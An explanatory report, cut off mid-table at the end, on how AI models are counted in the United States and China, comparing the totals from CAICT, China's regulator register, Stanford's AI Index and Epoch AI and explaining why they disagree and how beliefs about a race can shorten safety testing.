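# Counting AI Models in the United States and China, and What Competition Does to Safety

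## What is an AI model, and in what sense are the two countries racing?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments, state media and research institutes compare the two countries by how many models each has produced, how large the models are and how well they do on tests, and many describe the comparison as a race. Their national totals differ by a factor of dozens, and the sources disagree on which country leads. The comparison matters for safety because a developer or government that believes a rival is close behind may decide it cannot risk slowing down.

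### Models, parameters and training compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Most models in these comparisons are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots and the software agents that write and test code generate their output this way. In Chinese statistics, "large model" is a broader term that can also cover image, speech and industry-specific systems.

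The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, compare its prediction with the token that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The Chinese technology company Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

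The number of parameters is a common but rough measure of a model's size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends on both the model's size and how much text the developer used, so two models can differ much more in compute than in size. Luong lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, at an estimated 1.7 to 3 trillion parameters and Qwen3-Max at 1 trillion. On these figures, Grok 4 had at most three times as many parameters as Qwen3-Max but used about 33 times as much training compute (5 × 10^26 FLOP against 1.5 × 10^25).

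Many recent models also leave most of their parameters unused at any given moment, a design called mixture of experts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

### From one base model to many releases

The first and usually longest stage of training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer then trains it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

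This later training can change a model a great deal. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced K3.1 Pro in October. It made K3.1 Pro by putting K3 through reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas and replacing some of its internal layers with ones that need less computation. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score rose only from 47% to 52%. Moonshot also sells a "Highspeed" variant at twice the price, which the company says is just as intelligent and two to three times as fast. A reader could fairly count K3, K3.1 Pro and the Highspeed variant as one model, two or three.

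A model family is a group of related models that a developer releases under one name in several sizes and versions. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 as an expensive flagship, Astra, and a cheaper model, Sol, at a quarter of the price per token (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. Alibaba has gone furthest, with more than 460 openly released models in one family by its Qwen team's count, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, published in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Company size explains part of the difference. Alibaba's cloud business is large enough to support many sizes at once, while smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on a single flagship, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford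 policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025).

Outsiders add many more by making derivatives, which are existing models that someone has trained further or altered. For instance, a hospital might train a general model on medical records, or a hobbyist might store each parameter with fewer digits so that the model fits on a home computer. The Qwen team put the number of Qwen derivatives above 300,000 in August 2026. But 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, gave a figure of just over 170,000 in December. Growth cannot explain the difference, because the later figure is smaller.

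### Open and closed weights

Outsiders can make derivatives freely only if they have the parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or the developer's partners, and customers use it through an app or an interface that lets their software send it requests. The developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one. "Open-source" in the strict sense would also require releasing the training data and code, which Meinhardt and colleagues note few developers do.

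A model that is free to download may still be too large to run at home. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, and even heavy compression only reduces it to about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold.

Leading American developers usually release closed models, while leading Chinese developers usually release open-weight ones. Luong says the American companies keep their models closed because they spend heavily on training runs and guard what they learn as trade secrets. Open release has helped Chinese developers win credibility and users abroad, and each success has put pressure on the others to do the same. Baidu's chief executive was among China's most prominent defenders of closed models until the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

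Both countries have exceptions. Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, though it promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models.

### Who makes the leading models

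A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In the Fortune commentary *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China's field is spread across more companies. Gul names the specialists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai; Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun and TikTok's owner ByteDance; and less likely entrants such as the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

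| Developer | Country | Prominent model, December 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | Closed |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | Open |
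| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Open |

Which of these models is best depends on the test. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into a single index. In mid-November, the index ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third, according to the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), used 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Astra came first with 19.3%, Fable second with 16.4% and Neon sixth. On the website Arena, where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first and Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure what people like, which is not quite the same as ability. Arena's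 users ranked the older Kimi K3 above K3.1 Pro, for example.

All three rankings have an American model at the top. No Chinese model was in Arena's overall top 20 that week, so Gul's "dozens" of competitive Chinese companies are better described as close behind the frontier than on it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public American one by about three months.

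### Racing, and for what

Race dynamics are the ways competitors change their choices because each expects a rival to gain if it slows down. Suppose two companies each have a new model almost ready and plan two months of safety testing. The first hears, perhaps wrongly, that the second will release in three weeks. It expects to lose customers if it keeps to its plan, so it cuts its testing to three weeks. The second learns of this and does the same. Each would have preferred the longer tests if the other had kept to them too.

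Two competing companies can be in the same country or on opposite sides of the Pacific. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the newly revised index of Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 was in first place by November 17. Both times, the lead passed from one American company to another. Gul finds that Chinese companies also compete as hard with each other as with foreign rivals. Much of the pressure that people attribute to the other country may therefore come from competitors at home.

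People who talk about a race between the countries also treat at least three contests as one. American companies lead the contest to build the most capable model, which is the one that test scores measure.

The contest for the widest use looks different. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026). Qwen alone passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to the Global Times article, while Google's open models had 418 million and Meta's 227 million. Download counts leave out closed models, which make up nearly everything the leading American companies sell. They are also a poor measure of the frontier. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on an earlier Hugging Face survey, reports that models with under a billion parameters made up 83% of all downloads of models of known size, and models with over 100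 billion made up 1%. No central source records how much people use a model after downloading it, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, because they can run it on any suitable machine.

The two countries are also competing for military and economic power. A country gains that power from a model only when its factories, offices and armed forces use it, which a lead in test scores does not guarantee. Luong argues that China is focusing on this kind of deployment. Its cabinet, the State Council, made widespread adoption the organising principle of its AI policy in August 2025. Cheap open models in factories and robots produce data about physical work, and American companies might find that data hard to match even if their models stayed ahead. Luong leaves open whether China chose to focus on deployment or did so because US export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. The United States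 spends far more. Four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in computing infrastructure, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, according to Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Luong cites. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion.

Counting models does not show who is ahead in any of these contests, and there is no agreed way to count them. In a ranking of open-weight models that Meinhardt and colleagues took from Arena's votes in December 2025, 22 Chinese releases placed above the best American one. All 22 came from five developers. Seven were DeepSeek's, and five were versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. A model's nationality can also be unclear. According to 腾讯科技, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. One could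 reasonably count these under either country or leave them out.

Beliefs about who is ahead also influence how cautious companies are willing to be. A company that thinks its nearest rival is a year behind can spend two months on testing and still expect to keep its lead. If it thinks the rival is three weeks behind, it would expect to lose the lead by spending the same two months. A misleading count of models can create that impression even when no rival is that close.

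## How many models does each country have, by the main counts?

Published totals range from 4 to 1,509 models for China and from 26 to about 100 for the United States. The largest Chinese counts have no matching American figure. Chinese state institutes count "large models", and China's internet regulator counts the AI services that companies file with it. Two American research groups keep much shorter lists, limited to models that are important in some way or took a great deal of computing to train.

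### Chinese totals of large models

A widely quoted comparison from 2023 counted models with more than a billion parameters. Press accounts usually report about 79 Chinese models and 100 American ones. These figures are second-hand, and the American one looks rounded. A billion parameters was already a low threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had reached 175 billion in 2020.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a much larger total the next year. Its white paper on the digital economy, released on July 2, 2024, counted 1,328 large models worldwide and put China's share at 36%, according to China Daily's *【双语财讯】报告:中国人工智能大模型数量全球占比36%* (2024). That is about 478 Chinese models. The article gives no American share, but the United States ranked first, so its share must have been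 between 36% and 64%, or about 480 to 850 models. The article's English text uses the term "large language models", while its Chinese text uses the broader term "large models".

The claim that China has more models than any other country rests on a figure from July 2025. By then China had released 1,509 of the 3,755 large models launched worldwide, according to *China tops global AI model count with over 1,500 large models released* (2025) from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), carried on the Shanghai city government's website, gives the same numbers. Both articles rely on the state news agency Xinhua, which took the totals from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

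CGTN credits CAICT only with the figures for companies and attributes the model totals to "information presented" at the conference, though CAICT may have compiled those too. CGTN gives no minimum size for a large model. Neither article gives the number of American models among the 3,755. All countries other than China had 2,246 between them, and if China ranked first, the United States had at most 1,508.

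If the 2024 and 2025 totals belong to one series, China's count roughly tripled in a year, from about 478 to 1,509, while the count for the rest of the world grew from about 850 to 2,246. China would then have overtaken the United States even though more than half of the new models came from outside China.

There does not seem to be a newer total. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a long report on the AI industry published in January, has no national count of models, though it does count those hosted on open-source platforms. Chinese platforms hosted 405,000 in December 2025, equal to 18% of the number on Hugging Face, up from 11% at the start of the year. Hugging Face therefore held about 2.25 million. These figures show where people store models, not who made them, and Hugging Face hosts a great many Chinese models.

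In the same report, CAICT finds that markedly fewer companies are still building base models and regularly releasing new ones. It names nine leading language models of late 2025 as examples, five Chinese and four American.

CAICT does publish company counts for both countries. In September 2025 the United States had 13,725 AI companies and China had 6,003, out of 37,664 worldwide, according to *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026). By June 2026 the Chinese number had passed 6,600, according to a China Daily (2026) article that again gives no total for models. CAICT has also led the drafting of two industry standards, one defining the AI sector and the other defining an AI company.

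### China's register of AI services

The latest Chinese figure comes from *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the regulator and registered 955 apps and functions with its local offices.

The filing procedure covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilize the public. A provider registers with a local office instead if its app or function simply calls a model that someone has already filed. For example, if a company trains a model and opens a chatbot to the public, it files the chatbot. A travel agency that then builds an app to pass customers' questions to the same model registers the app. Once either product is running, its provider must display the model's name and the filing or registration number.

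The regulator updates the figures every two months. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that 988 generative AI services had completed filing by June 30 (*国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and that another 124 did so in July and August (*国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026).

| Two months ending | New services filed | Total filed | New apps registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
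| June 30, 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

Companies have been filing about two services a day. Registrations of apps built on other companies' models have grown much faster, more than tripling between the first period and the last. Each total equals the previous total plus the new entries, so either no service left the register in those months or the regulator does not subtract services that close. If it does not subtract them, 1,245 is the number of services ever filed, not the number now running.

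The register covers services offered in China, so it has no American figure. It is the best documented of the Chinese counts because the regulator publishes the total, with a date and a rule for what counts.

### Notable models in Stanford's AI Index

The American count most often used in comparisons with China comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI). According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States released 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30. South Korea came third with 5. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, which is counted separately from China, had one each.

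Stanford takes its models from Epoch AI, a research group whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch's staff mark a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or was cited many times. The 2026 report uses the database as it stood on February 12, 2026. A model counts toward a country's total if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors at institutions in both countries adds one to each total. Stanford HAI warns that the result is "not a census" of all AI models.

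A few companies account for most of the total. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025 and Google had 12, so the two together had one more than all of China. Alibaba was next with 11, more than a third of China's total. Anthropic had 7, xAI 5 and DeepSeek 4, while Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Meta had 3 each. Only one of the year's 95 notable models came from a university working alone.

Over a longer period, the American lead is much larger. Between 2014 and 2025, Google produced 191 notable models, Meta 86, OpenAI 59, Microsoft 42 and Nvidia 29. The most productive Chinese institutions were Tsinghua University with 26 and Alibaba with 25. Alibaba released almost half of its 25 in 2025.

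The gap in annual releases seems to have narrowed. The AI Index counted 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2023, or about four to one, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. For 2025 the ratio was five to three, with 30 Chinese models. But Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so totals from different editions are not strictly comparable. The 2026 edition reports that both countries released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, so steady growth in Chinese releases cannot explain the narrower ratio.

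### Counts by training compute

Epoch also counts models by training compute. Its broader list, which covers what it calls large-scale models, includes every model in the database whose known or estimated training compute is above 10^23 FLOP. That threshold is low by current standards. According to the estimates in Luong's paper, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 150 times that much compute and xAI's Grok 4 used 5,000 times as much.

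Epoch AI finds that developers in the United States made over half of the known large-scale models and developers in China made a quarter, which implies an American lead of more than two to one. China's share has been growing. Epoch's page, whose chart runs to about September 2025, gives only shares for these two countries, but it gives counts for the European Union (45 models) and the United Kingdom (42). In the chart, Epoch assigns an international company's models to the country where the company has its headquarters, and it puts joint projects between developers in different countries in a separate "multinational" group.

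The shorter list uses a threshold a hundred times higher, 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union's AI Act also uses to pick out models for closer regulation. Epoch AI had identified 33 such models by mid-2025. American developers made 26 of them, Chinese developers made 4, the French company Mistral made 2 and the Saudi oil company Aramco made 1. The Chinese models are ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus from the company now called Z.ai. The American total would be 20 without the six models from Google, whose AI division has its headquarters in London.

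To build the list, Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven developers it knew had enough hardware. ByteDance was the only Chinese developer among them. Epoch looked at other developers more briefly. It also searched leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, for models that scored about as well as those already known to be near the threshold. Epoch counts all variants of a model as one, so the many adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 do not add to the American figure.

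Many of the entries are estimates. Epoch could calculate compute directly where a developer published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, as with Doubao-pro and Pangu Ultra. For many closed models, it had to estimate compute from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list. Even if all 22 were Chinese and above the threshold, China would only tie the United States at 26.

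A more serious weakness is that the list only shows where the two countries stood in mid-2025. It omits Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, which are both above 10^25 FLOP by Luong's figures, and all the leading models of December 2026. Both countries will have more models above that level now.

### The counts side by side

Six of the seven counts compare the two countries. The United States leads in five of them, and China leads in the July 2025 total of large models. That total includes 1,509 Chinese models, about 50 times the 30 in the AI Index, because the two counts have very different rules for what to include and the AI Index figure covers a single year. For the same reason, it makes no sense to compare a Chinese figure from one row of the table with an American figure from another.

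| Count | Date | What qualifies | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tally, as usually reported | 2023 | Models above 1 billion parameters | About 100 | About 79 | United States |
| CAICT white paper | July 2024 | Large models worldwide (1,328) | Not given; between about 480 and 850 | About 478 (36%) | United States |
| World AI Conference total | July 2025 | Large models worldwide (3,755) | Not given; at most 1,508 | 1,509 | China |
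| Cyberspace Administration of China register | October 31, 2026 | Generative AI services filed in China | Not covered | 1,245, plus 955 registered apps | No comparison |
| Stanford AI Index | Releases in 2025 | Notable models | 50 | 30 | United States |
| Epoch AI, large-scale models | About September 2025 | Training compute above 10^23 FLOP | Over half | A quarter | United States |
| Epoch AI, largest models | Mid-2025 | Training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP | 26 | 4 | United States |

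## Why do the counts disagree?

The counts disagree mainly because counters differ on what to treat as a single model and which models are important enough to include. These two differences explain most of the gap between the 1,509 Chinese models in the 2025 conference total and the 30 in the AI Index. How counters find models, assign them to countries and revise old totals usually matters less, but any of these can change which country seems to be gaining.

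### Families, sizes and derivatives

Suppose country A has four AI developers that each release one model, while country B has two developers that each release a model in five sizes. Country A leads 4 to 2 if we count developers, but country B leads 10 to 4 if we count each size as a release. If B's developers update all five sizes later in the year, B's lead in releases grows to 20 to 4. All of these counts are accurate, but none shows which country has the best model.

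In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family alone accounted for over 100 downloadable models, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. For the same year, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) credited Alibaba with at most six notable models. Families get this big because each combination of size, version and number format counts as a separate download. Five sizes, each offered as a base model and a chat model in three number formats, make 30 models. Qwen 2.5 therefore has more downloadable models than the 98 notable models Stanford HAI now lists for the whole world in 2024.

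Derivatives make the difference even larger. Jin and colleagues studied American and Chinese models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran open-weight models through the same six tests. Of the 1,981 models in their final sample, only 189 were official releases from developers such as Meta and Alibaba. The other 1,792 were derivatives, more than nine for every official release. The ratio for all models on the internet is probably much higher, since many people never submit their models for testing. The two published figures for Qwen derivatives both work out to several hundred for each official Qwen model.

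Counts of derivatives can favor either country, depending on which models people adapted. Jin and colleagues compared two pairs of models of similar size. In the smaller pair, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B had 207 derivatives and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B had 55. In the larger pair, Meta's Llama-3-8B had 287 and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B had 33. Some of these attributions are guesses, because the researchers inferred a model's ancestry from its name and other clues when its maker had not declared it.

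There is a reasonable case for counting derivatives as models. Jin and colleagues found that the best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the official releases in their size class, especially among small models. When a hospital trains a general model on medical records, the result is also a different product from the original.

The argument against counting this way is that the totals become enormous and consist mostly of things few people use. Going by Stanford HAI's quarterly figures, people uploaded about 1.2 million models to Hugging Face in 2025, or more than 12,000 for each of the year's 95 notable models. Stanford HAI doesn't measure how many of those uploads other people found useful, but its figures for GitHub, the main site for sharing code, give some idea. GitHub had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, and fewer than 4% of them had at least ten stars, which users give to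 projects they like.

From each model family, Epoch prefers to include the version that used the most training compute, and it adds other versions only if they are notable in their own right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older set of instructions for its staff and contributors, explains that including every size would give one design too much weight in the statistics. Under this rule, country B in the invented example would normally have two models and country A would have four.

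### How Epoch decides which models are notable

The AI Index takes its totals from Epoch, so they depend on what Epoch considers notable. To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation, has to learn from data, and must be something that somebody actually trained and not just a theoretical design. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, staff then mark a model as notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

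- more than 5,000 citations
- a training compute cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark (a standard test)
- historical significance equivalent to the criteria above
- notability at least as great as the criteria above, at the discretion of Epoch's staff

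Several of these criteria require judgment. To count a model as state of the art, Epoch AI needs good reason to believe that it was the best in existence at a task of genuine interest. It recognizes a benchmark that has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other convincing evidence, such as a good study of which model users prefer. They accepted GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, because its developers had compared it with other models on a weather database. A model that performed worse than its rivals can still count as historically significant if it influenced later work.

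The cost criterion appears to exclude cheaply trained models, which matters for the comparison because Chinese developers often have less computing power. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026).

Once any developer has spent more than $100 million on training a model, the 1% rule sets the minimum for everyone, because 1% of that cost is more than $1 million. If the most expensive model were American and cost $500 million, for example, a Chinese model would have to cost at least $5 million to qualify this way.

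If cost is proportional to compute and xAI's Grok 4 was the most expensive model, the compute estimates in Luong's paper put the 2025 cutoff at roughly one percent of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5 × 10^24. Qwen3-Max used three times that amount and would qualify. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would not, although that is ten times the threshold for Epoch's list of large-scale models.

A model that fails the cost test can still qualify in other ways, but some of them are hard for a cheap open-weight model. Nobody can count the monthly users of a model that people download and run on their own machines. Citations take years to build up. A model that comes a close second on every benchmark at a tenth of the cost is not the state of the art on any of them. The discretionary criterion covers this last case. Epoch AI's example is a model on the "Pareto frontier of cost-efficiency" for an important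 task, meaning no other model does the task as well for less money.

Epoch's staff counted nine notable models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in 2025, so they have clearly not excluded the Chinese companies known for training cheaply. They may still miss less famous models, because someone has to notice that a model is unusually efficient before making an exception for it. The *Epoch Database Guide* describes a field that records which criteria each model met, so researchers could check how much the American and Chinese totals depend on each criterion.

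The criteria have also changed. The Epoch AI guide, last updated in February 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion. The 5,000 figure appears in documentation that describes the database as of June 13, 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI's main data page still listed 1,000 citations and a cost threshold of $1 million, without the 1% rule. The documentation's *Changelog* does not mention the higher citation threshold, so it is unclear when staff began to apply it.

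Totals from the same database also vary widely depending on which part of it people use. Besides the full list, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes three subsets: notable, large-scale and frontier models. A model counts as "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out, so a model trained with less compute is excluded however capable it is.

### What registers and searches can find

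China's internet regulator can publish an exact number of generative AI services, 1,245, because companies have to file them with it. The United States has no such register, so nobody knows how many generative AI services American companies offer the public.

An American register might well be longer than the Chinese one. CAICT counts about twice as many AI companies in the United States as in China, and many of them sell chatbots, writing tools and image generators. But the number of companies is only weak evidence of the number of services, because one company may run ten and another none.

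The Chinese register is also an imperfect count of models. It leaves out a model that a manufacturer uses only inside its own factories, for example, and it can count one model twice if two filed services run on it. The register is a good measure of how many AI products Chinese companies have offered to the public, which is what the regulator needs to know.

To find models, Epoch's staff read the news, follow releases from the leading developers and check benchmark results, and an automated process searches Google for new models every week. According to the Epoch AI documentation, the most prominent models usually enter the database within days of release, while less prominent ones can take months. Epoch describes the list as "non-exhaustive" on its main data page.

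This kind of search probably finds American models more easily than Chinese ones, because English-language news covers American companies most and many Chinese developers announce their work first on Chinese platforms. Stanford HAI warned in its 2025 edition that Epoch may overlook models from countries that receive less coverage, and asked readers to report missing ones. It did not name China, and the best-known Chinese models now get plenty of attention abroad, so the search is more likely to miss mid-tier Chinese models.

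Coverage also varies by type of model. Epoch considers its list most thorough for language and vision models developed since 2018, which made up about two-thirds of its 3,545 entries in June 2026. It expects its coverage to be worse in specialized areas such as audio generation. The Chinese totals of "large models" can include speech and industry-specific systems, which Epoch has searched for less carefully.

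Counts of open-source projects have a similar problem. Among AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, Stanford HAI's AI Index attributes 32% to the United States and 11% to China. Stanford HAI says the 11% figure is probably too low because the index leaves out Gitee and GitCode, domestic sites that many Chinese developers use.

Some models appear in no count. Epoch requires reliable documentation that a model exists, and a model filed with China's regulator has to be part of a service. Neither list will include a model that a developer in either country uses only internally and never announces.

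### Models with more than one nationality

The AI Index counts a model toward a country's total if at least one author works at an institution there. If 49 of a paper's authors work in Beijing and one works in California, the model adds one to China's total and one to America's. Stanford HAI does not publish how many models it counts twice this way.

Stanford HAI seems to have credited most of Google's models to the United States alone, which suggests that the rule is not as simple as it sounds. Google's 12 notable models in 2025 include those of DeepMind, its London-based AI division, but the United Kingdom's total for the year was one.

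Including Hong Kong's one notable model makes a smaller difference, raising China's total for 2025 from 30 to 31. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a summary of the same report by Data Party THU, gives China 31 without explanation, though adding Hong Kong's model would account for the figure. Institutions can also operate on both sides of the border. The year's list includes one model from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and another from a research institute that the Chinese University of Hong Kong runs in Shenzhen, on the mainland.

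A harder problem is that developers in one country increasingly build on models from the other. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation, while prominent American developers release products based on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

Cursor, an American company that makes a popular tool for writing software, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared several base models on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor trained the model further on a large amount of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks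 designed to resemble real Cursor sessions.

When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not make clear that the model was built on Kimi. It confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said Kimi accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest.

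In August 2026 the American legal software company Harvey announced Tenet, which it made by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 on about 1,750 legal tasks. In each task, the model had to do a piece of work for a law firm using a folder of documents, and another Kimi model graded the result against an expert's checklist. Tenet fully completed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on the hidden part of Harvey's own legal benchmark.

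Harvey used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so most of the parameters in Tenet are Moonshot's. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, which previously sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*.

Composer 2 and Tenet would both be American under the AI Index's rule, because the people who made them work at American companies. Jin and colleagues give a derivative the nationality of its base model, which makes both Chinese. A third option would be to go by where most of the training took place. Composer 2 would then be American, on Robinson's figures, and Tenet would almost certainly be Chinese. None of these rules is obviously wrong. The AI Index's rule shows where the developers are, and Jin and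 colleagues' rule shows whose models other people choose to build on.

Which country leads can depend on whether models are assigned by the developer's location or by the base model's origin. In the invented example, country A had four developers with one model each and country B had two developers with one family each. Suppose one of A's developers had started from B's open weights. Counting each family once, A leads 4 to 2 if models are assigned by the developer's location, but the countries tie at 3 if they are assigned by the base model's origin.

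A rule based on the base model only works if counters know what the base model was. Cursor's users found out by chance, and other companies may have kept similar choices quiet. Fortune reported that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for Inkling, a model it released in July 2026. Inkling could have learned from Kimi K2.5 without containing any of its parameters, and neither rule would account for that indirect influence.

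Compute counts have a similar problem. The older Epoch AI guide defines a model's training compute as the total from its initial training and any later training. By that definition, Composer 2's total would include the compute Moonshot used in China. An American developer could therefore get a model past a compute threshold mainly by starting from a large Chinese one. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP avoids the most obvious form of this problem by counting all variants of a model as one.

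The nationality of individual developers is even harder to establish. The AI Index used to locate GitHub projects in China and Hong Kong by internet address, but it switched to the locations in users' profiles because so many people there hide their addresses with virtual private networks. Jin and colleagues compared GitHub activity in the two countries by assigning everything before 6 p.m. on the clock in their data to China and everything later to the United States. This method, which they describe as a proxy, assigns three-quarters of the day to China and has no category for developers in Europe or India.

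Commentators also choose the nationality that suits their argument. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, presents Tenet as evidence that Chinese models are becoming more appealing. Harvey describes the same model as its first open-weight model, and both descriptions are accurate.

### Revised totals and the apparent doubling of Chinese models

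The 2025 edition of the AI Index gave the United States 40 notable models and China 15 for 2024. The 2026 edition gives them 50 and 30 for 2025. Together, these figures seem to show that China's output doubled in a year while America's rose by a quarter. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) likewise reported that China's count "doubled from 15 the previous year" while America's "grew more modestly".

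But in the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that output fell in both countries in 2025. Between the two editions, Epoch added models it had missed, which changed the figures for 2024, including the worldwide totals.

| Year of release | Notable models worldwide, 2025 edition | Notable models worldwide, 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
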